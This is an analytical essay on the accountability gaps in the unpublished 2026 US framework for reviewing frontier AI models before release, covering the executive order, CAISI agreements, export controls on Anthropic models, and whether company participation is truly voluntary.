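# Unpublished voluntary AI safety frameworks: what accountability they and AI incident disclosure provide

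## What accountability requires, and what can be kept unpublished

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of terms that AI companies agree on with a government, though no law requires them to accept it. In early August 2026, a White House official said the administration had completed one for reviewing the most advanced AI models before release. Fortune, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the framework and that the public would not get to see it.

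Governments have made arrangements of this kind with AI developers since 2023. Some are broad promises about testing and security. Others give government scientists access to a particular model before the public has it, so that they can check, for instance, how much it would help someone break into computer systems. To know whether either kind of arrangement restrains anyone, an outsider has to find out what the companies promised, whether they kept the promise, and what happens to them if they did not.

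Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Secrecy and voluntariness are separate problems, since a rule can have either one without the other, and they do different damage. Secrecy should be addressed first, because nobody can judge how much a voluntary promise is worth without knowing what was promised.

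### Accountability as a relation

Critics of such arrangements usually complain that they lack accountability, a term often used loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

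The forum can be a single person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens wants the account to be given to a specific forum. A company that addresses a statement to the public at large has informed people but has not yet given an account to anybody.

A voluntary framework can meet Bovens's requirement of an obligation, which is looser than his definition suggests. The obligation can be formal, informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. But the actor must feel obliged to come forward, and an actor free to give whatever account it likes does not qualify. A company can therefore enter an accountability relation voluntarily, provided it then answers the forum's questions and does not just discuss what it chooses.

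Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences or only reporting and debate. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only passing on information. He replaces "sanction" with the milder "consequences", since many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anyone, and bad publicity can end a career (his example is the former European commissioner Edith Cresson). The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

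The American administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw (2005), in *Structuring a “Dense Complexity”*, thinks that the charge of being "unaccountable" is always false, because everybody answers to somebody for something. A useful complaint has to name the kind of accountability that is missing. An AI developer answers to its investors and, to some extent, its customers, whatever the White House publishes. The political scientist Richard Mulgan, with whom Mashaw argues, would not count the customers, because he sees markets as being about efficiency. On Bovens's test, customers look like a borderline case, because they can leave but can seldom question the developer. Mashaw would ask six things of any arrangement: who is accountable, to whom, about what, through what process, by what standards and with what effects.

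For AI frameworks the two schemes boil down to five questions:

1. Who answers? It may be the company, one of its officers, or the government office that runs the review.
2. To whom? Candidates include a regulator, a court, a legislature, customers and voters.
3. Against what standard? Someone has to have written down what the company must do, and by when.
4. On what evidence? The forum needs test results, incident records or access to the model itself.
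5. With what consequence? A fine counts, and so does the loss of a contract or a reputation.

Mashaw treats evidence as part of the process. For AI models, it should be a separate question, because the developer holds the model and most of the facts about it. Even an outsider who knows the standard may be unable to tell whether the developer met it.

Here the companies answer to the government, and the government answers to the public. Bovens describes democracy as a chain of delegation from voters to their representatives and on to ministers and civil servants, in which each delegate owes an account to whoever delegated the task. An unpublished framework need not weaken the companies' accountability to the government, because officials who hold the text can question a developer about it. But it does weaken the government's accountability to everyone else. Axios, in *White House plans to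 keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), pointed out that policymakers, researchers and allies outside the process would have to guess how the administration meant to carry out the policy. They could hardly ask whether officials had demanded enough or had excused a company.

Officials and companies learn from each other under this arrangement, which is a real benefit. But Bovens names three purposes of accountability (democratic control, a check on abuse of power, and learning) and warns that an arrangement can serve one well and another badly. For example, the US standards institute NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements as a result of research and evaluations by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The companies learned from that work, but it leaves a voter hardly better able to judge the officials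 in charge. The learning also reaches fewer developers than it could. Bovens notes that a public process teaches others in a similar position what works and what people expect of them, and developers outside the arrangement miss that lesson.

### Transparency, responsibility and legal enforceability

People often use three other words as if they meant accountability, and each can apply where the rest do not.

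A developer that announces on its website that it skipped its usual safety tests is being transparent. But it has not acted responsibly, and if its country has no law on the matter, no court can intervene and nobody can make it explain itself. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability because it can supply a forum with information, but somebody still has to do the scrutinising.

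A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model, shelves the model and tells no one has acted responsibly, though no law required it to and no forum heard of the decision. Outsiders who learned of this years later might approve, but they could not have relied on the developer to do it.

An agreement can also be legally enforceable without providing accountability. A court will uphold a nondisclosure agreement between a developer and a contractor, but as long as both comply, neither explains its conduct to anyone.

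Accountability can in turn exist without the other three. A legislative committee might question the head of an agency behind closed doors about a subordinate's mistake, which broke no law, and then cut the agency's budget. The public learns nothing, no court has a role, and the agency head did not make the mistake, but all of Bovens's elements are present. Whether the parties to an unpublished framework are accountable therefore depends on whether some body outside the arrangement has the text and can act on it.

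### Four things that can be withheld

A government that keeps a framework secret may be withholding its text, its list of participants, the results of applying it, or its legal basis. It can publish any one of these without the others.

If a framework's text is unpublished, outsiders have no standard against which to judge compliance. A summary is a poor substitute because compliance depends on the exact wording. For example, "access before release" could mean a month or an afternoon. Outsiders also cannot tell when the parties change the terms.

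Without a published list of participants, the public can't tell who is accountable. A review of AI models may have two kinds of participants, the developers that submit models and the organisations that receive them early. Fortune listed the second group, the "trusted partners", among the unknowns of the US framework, and Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

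Evaluation results are the evidence a forum uses to question a developer. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total shows outsiders how much testing was done, but not which models did badly or whether a developer fixed anything. It also matters who selects what is published. The public learned of the security improvements of 2025 through blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose systems CAISI had tested. The posts may well have been accurate, but a forum that depends on the actor's own choice of evidence has less to question it with.

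The legal basis covers both the authority under which the government acts and whether the document binds anyone, so it bears mainly on consequences. It can be public and still be weak. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing and that draft bills to give it one had not passed. A body in that position is easy to redirect. PBS News's *AP sources* reported in November 2026 that staff of the government's AI safety centre, by then apparently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. An outsider who had the full text of every agreement would not find this informal reporting line in any of them, yet it changes the answer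 to "accountable to whom?".

### Three ways of being unpublished

When officials determine that releasing information could damage national security, they classify it, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. The US framework rests on President Trump's June 2026 order. Axios reported that the order makes the benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities classified, but Fortune read it as saying only that the benchmarking may be classified.

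A document can also be unclassified but unreleased, meaning that no official has found that publication would do harm and the office that holds it is free to release it. Axios found no requirement in the June order to publish the framework, so the choice is left to the White House. Choosing not to publish the framework is different from classifying it, but the two are easy to confuse when a single arrangement contains both. For example, NIST said CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, but a classified test does not make the agreement itself classified.

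"Shared with participants only" is a different kind of label because it describes who has a copy, whether or not the copy is classified. MeriTalk, citing Anthropic's own description, reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and passed the results to its US counterpart under a memorandum between the two institutes. That exchange allowed only the two institutes to check each other's work.

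The third label is arguably the most troubling for accountability, because only the participants can read the text. A classified text can still reach a forum, since a legislature can have cleared members and an agency can have a cleared inspector.

### What earlier arrangements published

The first large set of AI commitments was public from the start. In July 2023 the Biden White House published eight commitments that seven companies had accepted, such as to test models before release and protect them from theft. By late summer 2024, 16 companies had accepted them, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Because the wording was public, outside researchers could later score the companies against it.

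At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the British government published the text and the companies' names on its website. The companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks and to be open about carrying them out. Under the same public text, they may withhold details from the public when disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

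In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body from the Biden years, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. FedScoop judged that these went deeper than the 2023 commitments. However, the public could read less of them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* summarised the purpose of the memoranda without including their text. They were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute did release some results, including a joint report with its British counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

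The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST added that the parties to the earlier partnerships had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware named those parties as OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader who has neither version of the agreements cannot tell whether the renegotiation dropped a safety term, added one or changed only the institute's name.

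The Commerce Department removed even the announcement from its website within a week, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first returned an error and later led to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters's questions, so the reason is unknown and may have been trivial.

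In 2025 the British government published separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are short, general and not legally binding, and neither sets out the working terms on which British testers examine a given model.

| Arrangement | Full text published? | Participants | Results | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | Named | Mostly the companies' own reports | Voluntary pledge |
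| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Named | Companies' own reports, with exceptions for sensitive detail | Voluntary pledge |
| US AI Safety Institute agreements, 2024 | Apparently not; announced without the text | OpenAI, Anthropic | Some test reports | Non-binding memoranda |
| CAISI agreements, 2026 | Apparently not; announced without the text | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; renegotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic | A running total of evaluations in the announcement | Voluntary agreements; no statute establishes CAISI |
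| UK memoranda, 2025 | Yes, but without detailed testing terms | Anthropic, OpenAI | Some test reports | Non-binding memoranda |

US administrations of both parties have announced access agreements without publishing the wording, and the texts that governments did publish are mostly broad pledges. Withholding the wording is partly understandable when an agreement covers access to a single company's unreleased model, because it will touch on that company's trade secrets. This reason applies poorly to the US framework of 2026, which the White House has also left unpublished. The framework deals with access too, but it is a common procedure for many developers. A White House official told Axios, for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the administration was talking to "many more" industry partners than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

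## The US framework for reviewing frontier models before release

The order that called for the US framework is public, but the framework itself is not. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the government published it in the Federal Register, its official journal. Officials then wrote the framework, and most of what the public knows about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

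Each claim therefore needs a grade for the strength of its evidence. Official text is the strongest, at least as evidence of what the government wrote. A statement by a named official comes next, because reporters can go back to that person if it turns out to be false. An anonymous source may know just as much, but the reader has to trust the reporter's judgement. Such a claim is stronger when several outlets hear it independently. Inferences are the weakest, and at least one has circulated as if it had been reported.

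### What the executive order provides for

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigned two tasks, due within 60 days, to the departments of the Treasury, Defense (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department and the national cyber director, who heads a White House office called ONCD. The order does not mention CAISI, which had run the earlier tests.

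Section 3(a) requires the officials to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, which presumably means how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order makes classification of the process mandatory, a point on which press reports differed.

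The wording is less clear about whether the threshold is also classified. Axios reported that it is. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed for a nonprofit that is suing to obtain the text, argues that only the benchmarking method is meant to be classified. Yet Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed the same day, refers to "classified benchmarks and coverage thresholds", which seems to concede that the threshold is classified.

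The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean that the director only sets the threshold, or that the director also decides whether a particular model is above it. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so it can withhold them.

Section 3(b) of the order requires officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Under it, developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners who get the model early. A developer that does none of these things has not broken any rule in the order.

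The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this as up to 30 days before public release, but public release may come later, and the order sets no length for the period between the two releases. The whole process could therefore take much longer than 30 days. Protect Democracy's lawyers describe the government's access as "exclusive". The order doesn't use that word, but it is a fair inference from the sequence, at least as far as outside organisations are concerned.

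The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks or misuses the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the content of these requirements to the framework. Under the order, trusted partners' early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators of such infrastructure. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no rule about foreign governments.

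Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some critics think the arrangement amounts to licensing anyway. On its face, the clause only limits what officials can claim to be doing under section 3 and leaves their powers under other laws intact. Section 5(c) adds that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so if officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not rely on the order to get it released.

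Section 3 also does not specify how a review ends. Officials get access to a model but do not have to reach a finding about it, and there is no procedure for a model that turns out to be dangerous. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identified other gaps. The order did not define a covered frontier model. The review might miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were narrow or the review was too short. Federal systems holding sensitive details of models might also become a target for attackers.

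### From the abandoned signing to the closed briefing

Trump had nearly signed an earlier version on 21 May. According to Lawfare, the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft the day before, and called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quoted Trump as saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also quoted him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

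He did not specify which aspects. He may have meant the length of the review, which was 90 days in the May draft and is 30 in the signed order. The draft's figure is uncertain, because Fortune (2026) described voluntary testing "up to" 90 days before release, while SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote "at least" 90. SiliconANGLE also relayed a Politico report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had opposed the draft and that OpenAI had supported it. Industry pressure may have shortened the review, but this is an inference.

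The signed order also made the three departments responsible for designing the framework and left Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, a consulting role. The May draft would have had him design it, according to sources in The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. But his office, ONCD, still seems to have run the process. It reportedly circulated a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. It was also due to host the August briefing, according to a report from The Information relayed in SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

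An unnamed White House official told Axios on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. An official confirmed this for CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details of the contents. Forlini, reporting on the next day's briefing, was less sure that it was finished and wrote that the companies had come to review the "current draft". The official's account has since gained some support from the government's list of withheld records, in which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) found a seven-page document entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The companies probably saw that document or something close to it.

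Attendees at the White House briefing on 4 August included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. However, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of firms were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. According to Semafor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details of the framework before the meeting, which seems hard to reconcile with the reports that three of them had edited a draft. Semafor's sources may have meant the final version, or only a few people in each company may have seen the draft.

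Officials told the firms at the meeting that they would not release the text but would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The attendees did not leave with a copy. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* later reported that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they are "essentially relying on memory".

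This is a practical problem for the companies as well as for outsiders. Suppose a developer's lawyer wants to know whether the 30 days begin when the company uploads the model or when the government confirms receipt. The lawyer can't look it up and would have to ask the officials, who are the other party to the arrangement. The three companies that edited the draft are presumably better placed, because they can compare what they remember with an earlier text. A firm that first saw the framework on 4 August has only its recollection and any notes its staff made.

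Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had called in a letter for the framework to be published. The White House had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of it in reply to Protect Democracy's suit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Bot Mutiny reported the refusal on 6 November and had found no court ruling on it in the documents it reviewed.

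### What the framework reportedly contains

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, based on several people briefed on the White House meetings. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed-source model is one the developer keeps on its own systems. The framework reportedly does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and Nolan's source independently said the same.

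This definition does not match the order, which relies on a measured threshold of cyber capability. A closed model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking might meet the reported definition and still fall below the cyber threshold. An openly released model that excelled at hacking would meet the threshold but might fall outside the definition. The framework may contain a rule that reconciles the two tests, such as requiring a model to meet both, but nobody has reported one.

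Sources told three outlets that the framework leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The order makes no such distinction, so officials seem to have added the exemption while writing the framework. According to Axios, the text also makes clear that nothing in it restricts an open model after release. That is understandable, since no agency can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But it does not explain why open models should be exempt from review before release, when a mistake would be harder to undo than with a closed model. Officials may have had doubts about the exemption. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that on 4 August they told the companies they were considering including open-weight models.

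Axios's sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, that the models would be kept in high-security environments, and that detailed logs would show who used them. Various administration officials would reportedly take part, with no single office or agency in charge.

Axios did not specify whose employees it meant. Nolan thought the phrase "seems to suggest" the developer's own staff. In that case the framework would restrict internal deployment, the use of an unreleased model inside the company that built it, which Nolan notes many earlier governance proposals had missed. But the order mentions insider risk as a condition on the government's access, which fits a limit on government employees at least as well. Protect Democracy's lawyers cited the Axios article when they told the court, without noting the ambiguity, that public reporting described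 restrictions on "company employees". That may be true, but the Axios article does not settle it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Testers would then examine nearly the same model that customers get. But the developer would have little time to fix serious problems, and the government would learn nothing about the months when its staff were already using earlier versions.

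Two sources told Mitchell that some people in the AI industry felt officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work. Others said this was because the framework will change as the technology develops. If so, even an accurate memory of the August text will become outdated.

The table grades the main claims. "Official record, second-hand" refers to the government's list of withheld records as Bot Mutiny described it.

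| Matter | What is known | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Classified; measures cyber capability | Official text |
| Threshold for a covered model | Left to the NSA director, after consultation | Official text; that the threshold itself is classified is a reading of it |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Official text |
| Confidentiality and security terms | The order lists the subjects only | Official text |
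| Licensing | Section 3 authorises none | Official text |
| Postponement in May | Trump disliked "certain aspects" | Named official |
| Industry pressure as the cause of the shorter review | Some executives reportedly opposed the May draft | Inference |
| Completion by 1 August | Document dated 31 July | Unnamed White House official; official record, second-hand |
| Company edits to a draft | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented | Unnamed White House official and anonymous sources |
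| Ban on copying the final document | No scans or photographs | Anonymous sources, one outlet |
| Definition of a covered model | Closed-source, state-of-the-art, a national security risk | Anonymous sources; two outlets report that the terms lack definitions |
| Open-weight models | Exempt for now | Anonymous sources, three outlets |
| Restricted staff access | "Employees" have limited access during review | Anonymous sources, one outlet; that they are the developer's staff is an inference |
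| Secure storage and access logs | Required during review | Anonymous sources, one outlet |
| Reviewers | Various officials, no single agency | Anonymous sources, one outlet |
| Clearing of trusted partners | Messages to AI companies, 25 June to 17 September | Official record, second-hand |

Only one row relies on a named official, Trump, and he was talking about a draft that he refused to sign. The strongest evidence is about the order. No official seems to have described on the record what terms the framework adds to it.

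### How a company learns that its model is covered

A developer that wants to cooperate must first find out whether its model is covered. The order lets it ask the government, but the government's process for measuring models is classified. A large developer may employ people with security clearances who can discuss the result, while a smaller one may get a yes or no that it can't check or use to predict the answer for its next model.

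The order is also circular. It provides for government access to models that are already "covered", but the government can hardly measure a model's capabilities without access to it. Officials could avoid this problem by accepting the developer's own test results or by testing the model briefly first. The framework may resolve this, but nothing in the reports suggests that it does. A month after the briefing, Axios's sources said the open questions still included how to engage the government, who reviews the models and how to define a covered model.

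One of those sources said the government was in effect telling developers that they would know when they were making a new frontier model. This is probably workable for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose newest models are plainly at the frontier, but much less helpful to a company slightly behind them. Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out, and Semafor reported industry concern that firms not briefed on the framework might not opt in because they know too little about it. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

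At least one developer must have known that its model was covered, however. The government's list includes 27 emails and one letter in which it told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to "a covered model". These records date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were treating some model as covered more than a month before they finished the framework. The list does not name the model. OpenAI's next release is a plausible guess because, as Protect Democracy's lawyers noted, OpenAI agreed at about that time to limit distribution to partners vetted by the government.

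In the same records, the government says it drew its partners from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. If the developers submitted those lists, then a developer proposes customers and officials decide which of them get the model early. A hospital or software firm that was not already a customer would have no obvious way to get early access. Neither the criteria nor the names are public, so a firm that officials turned down could not tell whether they had treated a competitor differently.

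### Who answers, to whom and for what

The public record does not show who is accountable for the framework. The firms at the briefing reportedly agreed to the arrangement, but no list of participants has appeared and the form of their agreement is unclear. Within the government, the order makes three departments responsible for the design and the NSA director responsible for the threshold. ONCD handled the draft and the partner lists, and various officials carry out the reviews. If a review missed a serious flaw, each of these offices could plausibly blame another.

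Companies that take part answer to those officials, but it is less clear whom the officials answer to. The order requires no report to Congress, and Protect Democracy asserts in its complaint that Congress has not seen the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the decision to block publication and argued, in Nolan's article, that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

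The standard is partly public. If someone discloses the dates, anyone can check whether the government kept a model for more than 30 days. Outsiders cannot check whether the security requirements were "appropriate" or whether the participants met them, because those terms are in the unpublished text. Even that text might not give the threshold, since the number may exist only in a classified annex or a separate document.

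If the reports of access logs are correct, some evidence about the reviews should exist, but the logs would show who used a model, not what the testers found. Fewer findings may also be published. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised press reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. If the press reports were accurate, outsiders lost a source of test results in the same month that Trump ordered a classified benchmark.

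The order imposes no consequences on developers. Under section 3, a company can decline the review or withdraw halfway without penalty. Section 3 doesn't penalize officials for running a careless review either, and section 5(c) prevents anyone from using the order to sue them. The government does have powers outside the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of them, giving Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of the company's models.

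## Whether taking part is voluntary

The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic was formally separate from the framework, which officials had not finished writing in June. But the directive is the main reason critics doubt that a company can freely decline the review.

A company takes part in a scheme voluntarily if three conditions hold:

1. No law obliges it to take part.
2. It has an acceptable alternative to agreeing, so it can refuse without risking a loss that no sensible business would accept.
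3. It knows the terms.

Taking part may not be fully voluntary even when no law requires it, because the alternative may be unacceptable or the terms unknown. A farmer who sells everything to one supermarket has no legal duty to accept a lower price and knows exactly what the new price is, but he might lose the farm if he refuses. A tenant with plenty of other flats available is under no pressure, but if the landlord hides the second page of the lease, the tenant hasn't agreed to what is on it. Whether a legal duty exists is usually a yes-or-no question, but how acceptable the alternative is and how well a company knows the terms are matters of degree and can differ between companies.

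### No legal duty

The US framework meets the first condition, since the order creates no duty to submit a model and disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the government gave up little by including the disclaimer, because the order invokes no statute and courts would quickly block an industry-wide permit system without a statutory basis. According to Protect Democracy, the government had still not named a statute for the framework by September.

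Other laws still apply to developers, including export controls, which can require a government licence before foreigners get certain technology. The June directive imposed such a requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by name, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Lawyers disagree about whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The Harvard essay gives reasons to doubt that the rules cover access to a model. They control the "release" of technology, and a customer who sends questions to a model does not receive the model itself, even if someone could use the answers to train an imitation. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, which made the dispute less urgent, but it may well impose similar controls again.

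### The argument that the scheme works as a licence

A de facto licence is a permission that no law requires but that a company can't in practice do without. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the framework is part of one. The centre is left-leaning, but the charge also comes from the right. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

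1. The government controls things that developers need.
2. It has asked developers to limit their releases.
3. The developers complied.
4. So refusing is costly, and the scheme works as a licence.

The suspension of Fable 5 is the best evidence for the first premise. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood it to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration and considered the jailbreak minor, because it turned up a few simple, known flaws that other public models could also find.

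Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers. Protect Democracy says that no one had used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model before. Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for a limited set of organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic accepted security commitments. Anthropic had to stop selling a product, negotiate with officials and accept conditions before it got permission to sell again, which looks a lot like licensing.

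The government is also a customer. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) treats this as a warning to the rest of the industry. It notes that a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, so officials may have less freedom to punish a company this way than they thought.

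Critics support the second premise mainly with the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

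A second request came in September, after officials had finished the framework. ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Mint. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

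OpenAI complied with the June request and opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". Anthropic appears to have complied with the September request, since it did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, although it said this was because the model was available only to a set of US organisations. It is less clear whether OpenAI complied. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but the US government may have tested it earlier, in which case OpenAI did what the White House wanted.

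The Center for American Progress concludes that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives this some support. The company objected to this kind of access process as a long-term default but accepted it as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests that it did not feel free to launch whenever it liked.

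### What officials ordered, what they requested and what companies chose

These cases are less alike than the word "licensing" suggests, because only one of them involved a legal order.

| Case | Ordered | Requested | Chosen by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | No access for foreign nationals | Officials say they first asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak | Disabling the models for everyone; accepting security commitments |
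| GPT-5.6, June | Nothing reported | Limited release to partners the government approved | Complying; some staggering of the release |
| Models for the UK institute, September | Nothing reported | US testing first | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1; OpenAI gave the institute Astra at some point before release |

Even in the Fable case, the order did not require a worldwide shutdown. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Anthropic itself decided to cut off American customers, saying it could not otherwise be sure of complying. That is believable, because a consumer service seldom knows its users' nationality and Anthropic had little time to find out. The order formally allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company probably had no practical way to do so and still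 comply.

Accounts of the GPT-5.6 release differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. If OpenAI had to wait for approval, the government had a veto, which it would not have had if it was only told who was taking part. Axios also reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. So OpenAI might have launched the model gradually anyway, but the government introduced the approval requirement.

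In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners who get their strongest cyber models. A White House official denied this, saying the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Quartz (2026) quoted the official as adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The denial is hard to reconcile with the government's list of withheld records, which includes messages telling companies which partners it had cleared. The official could mean that a company may legally ignore such a message. If so, the denial addresses only the first condition of voluntariness, not the second.

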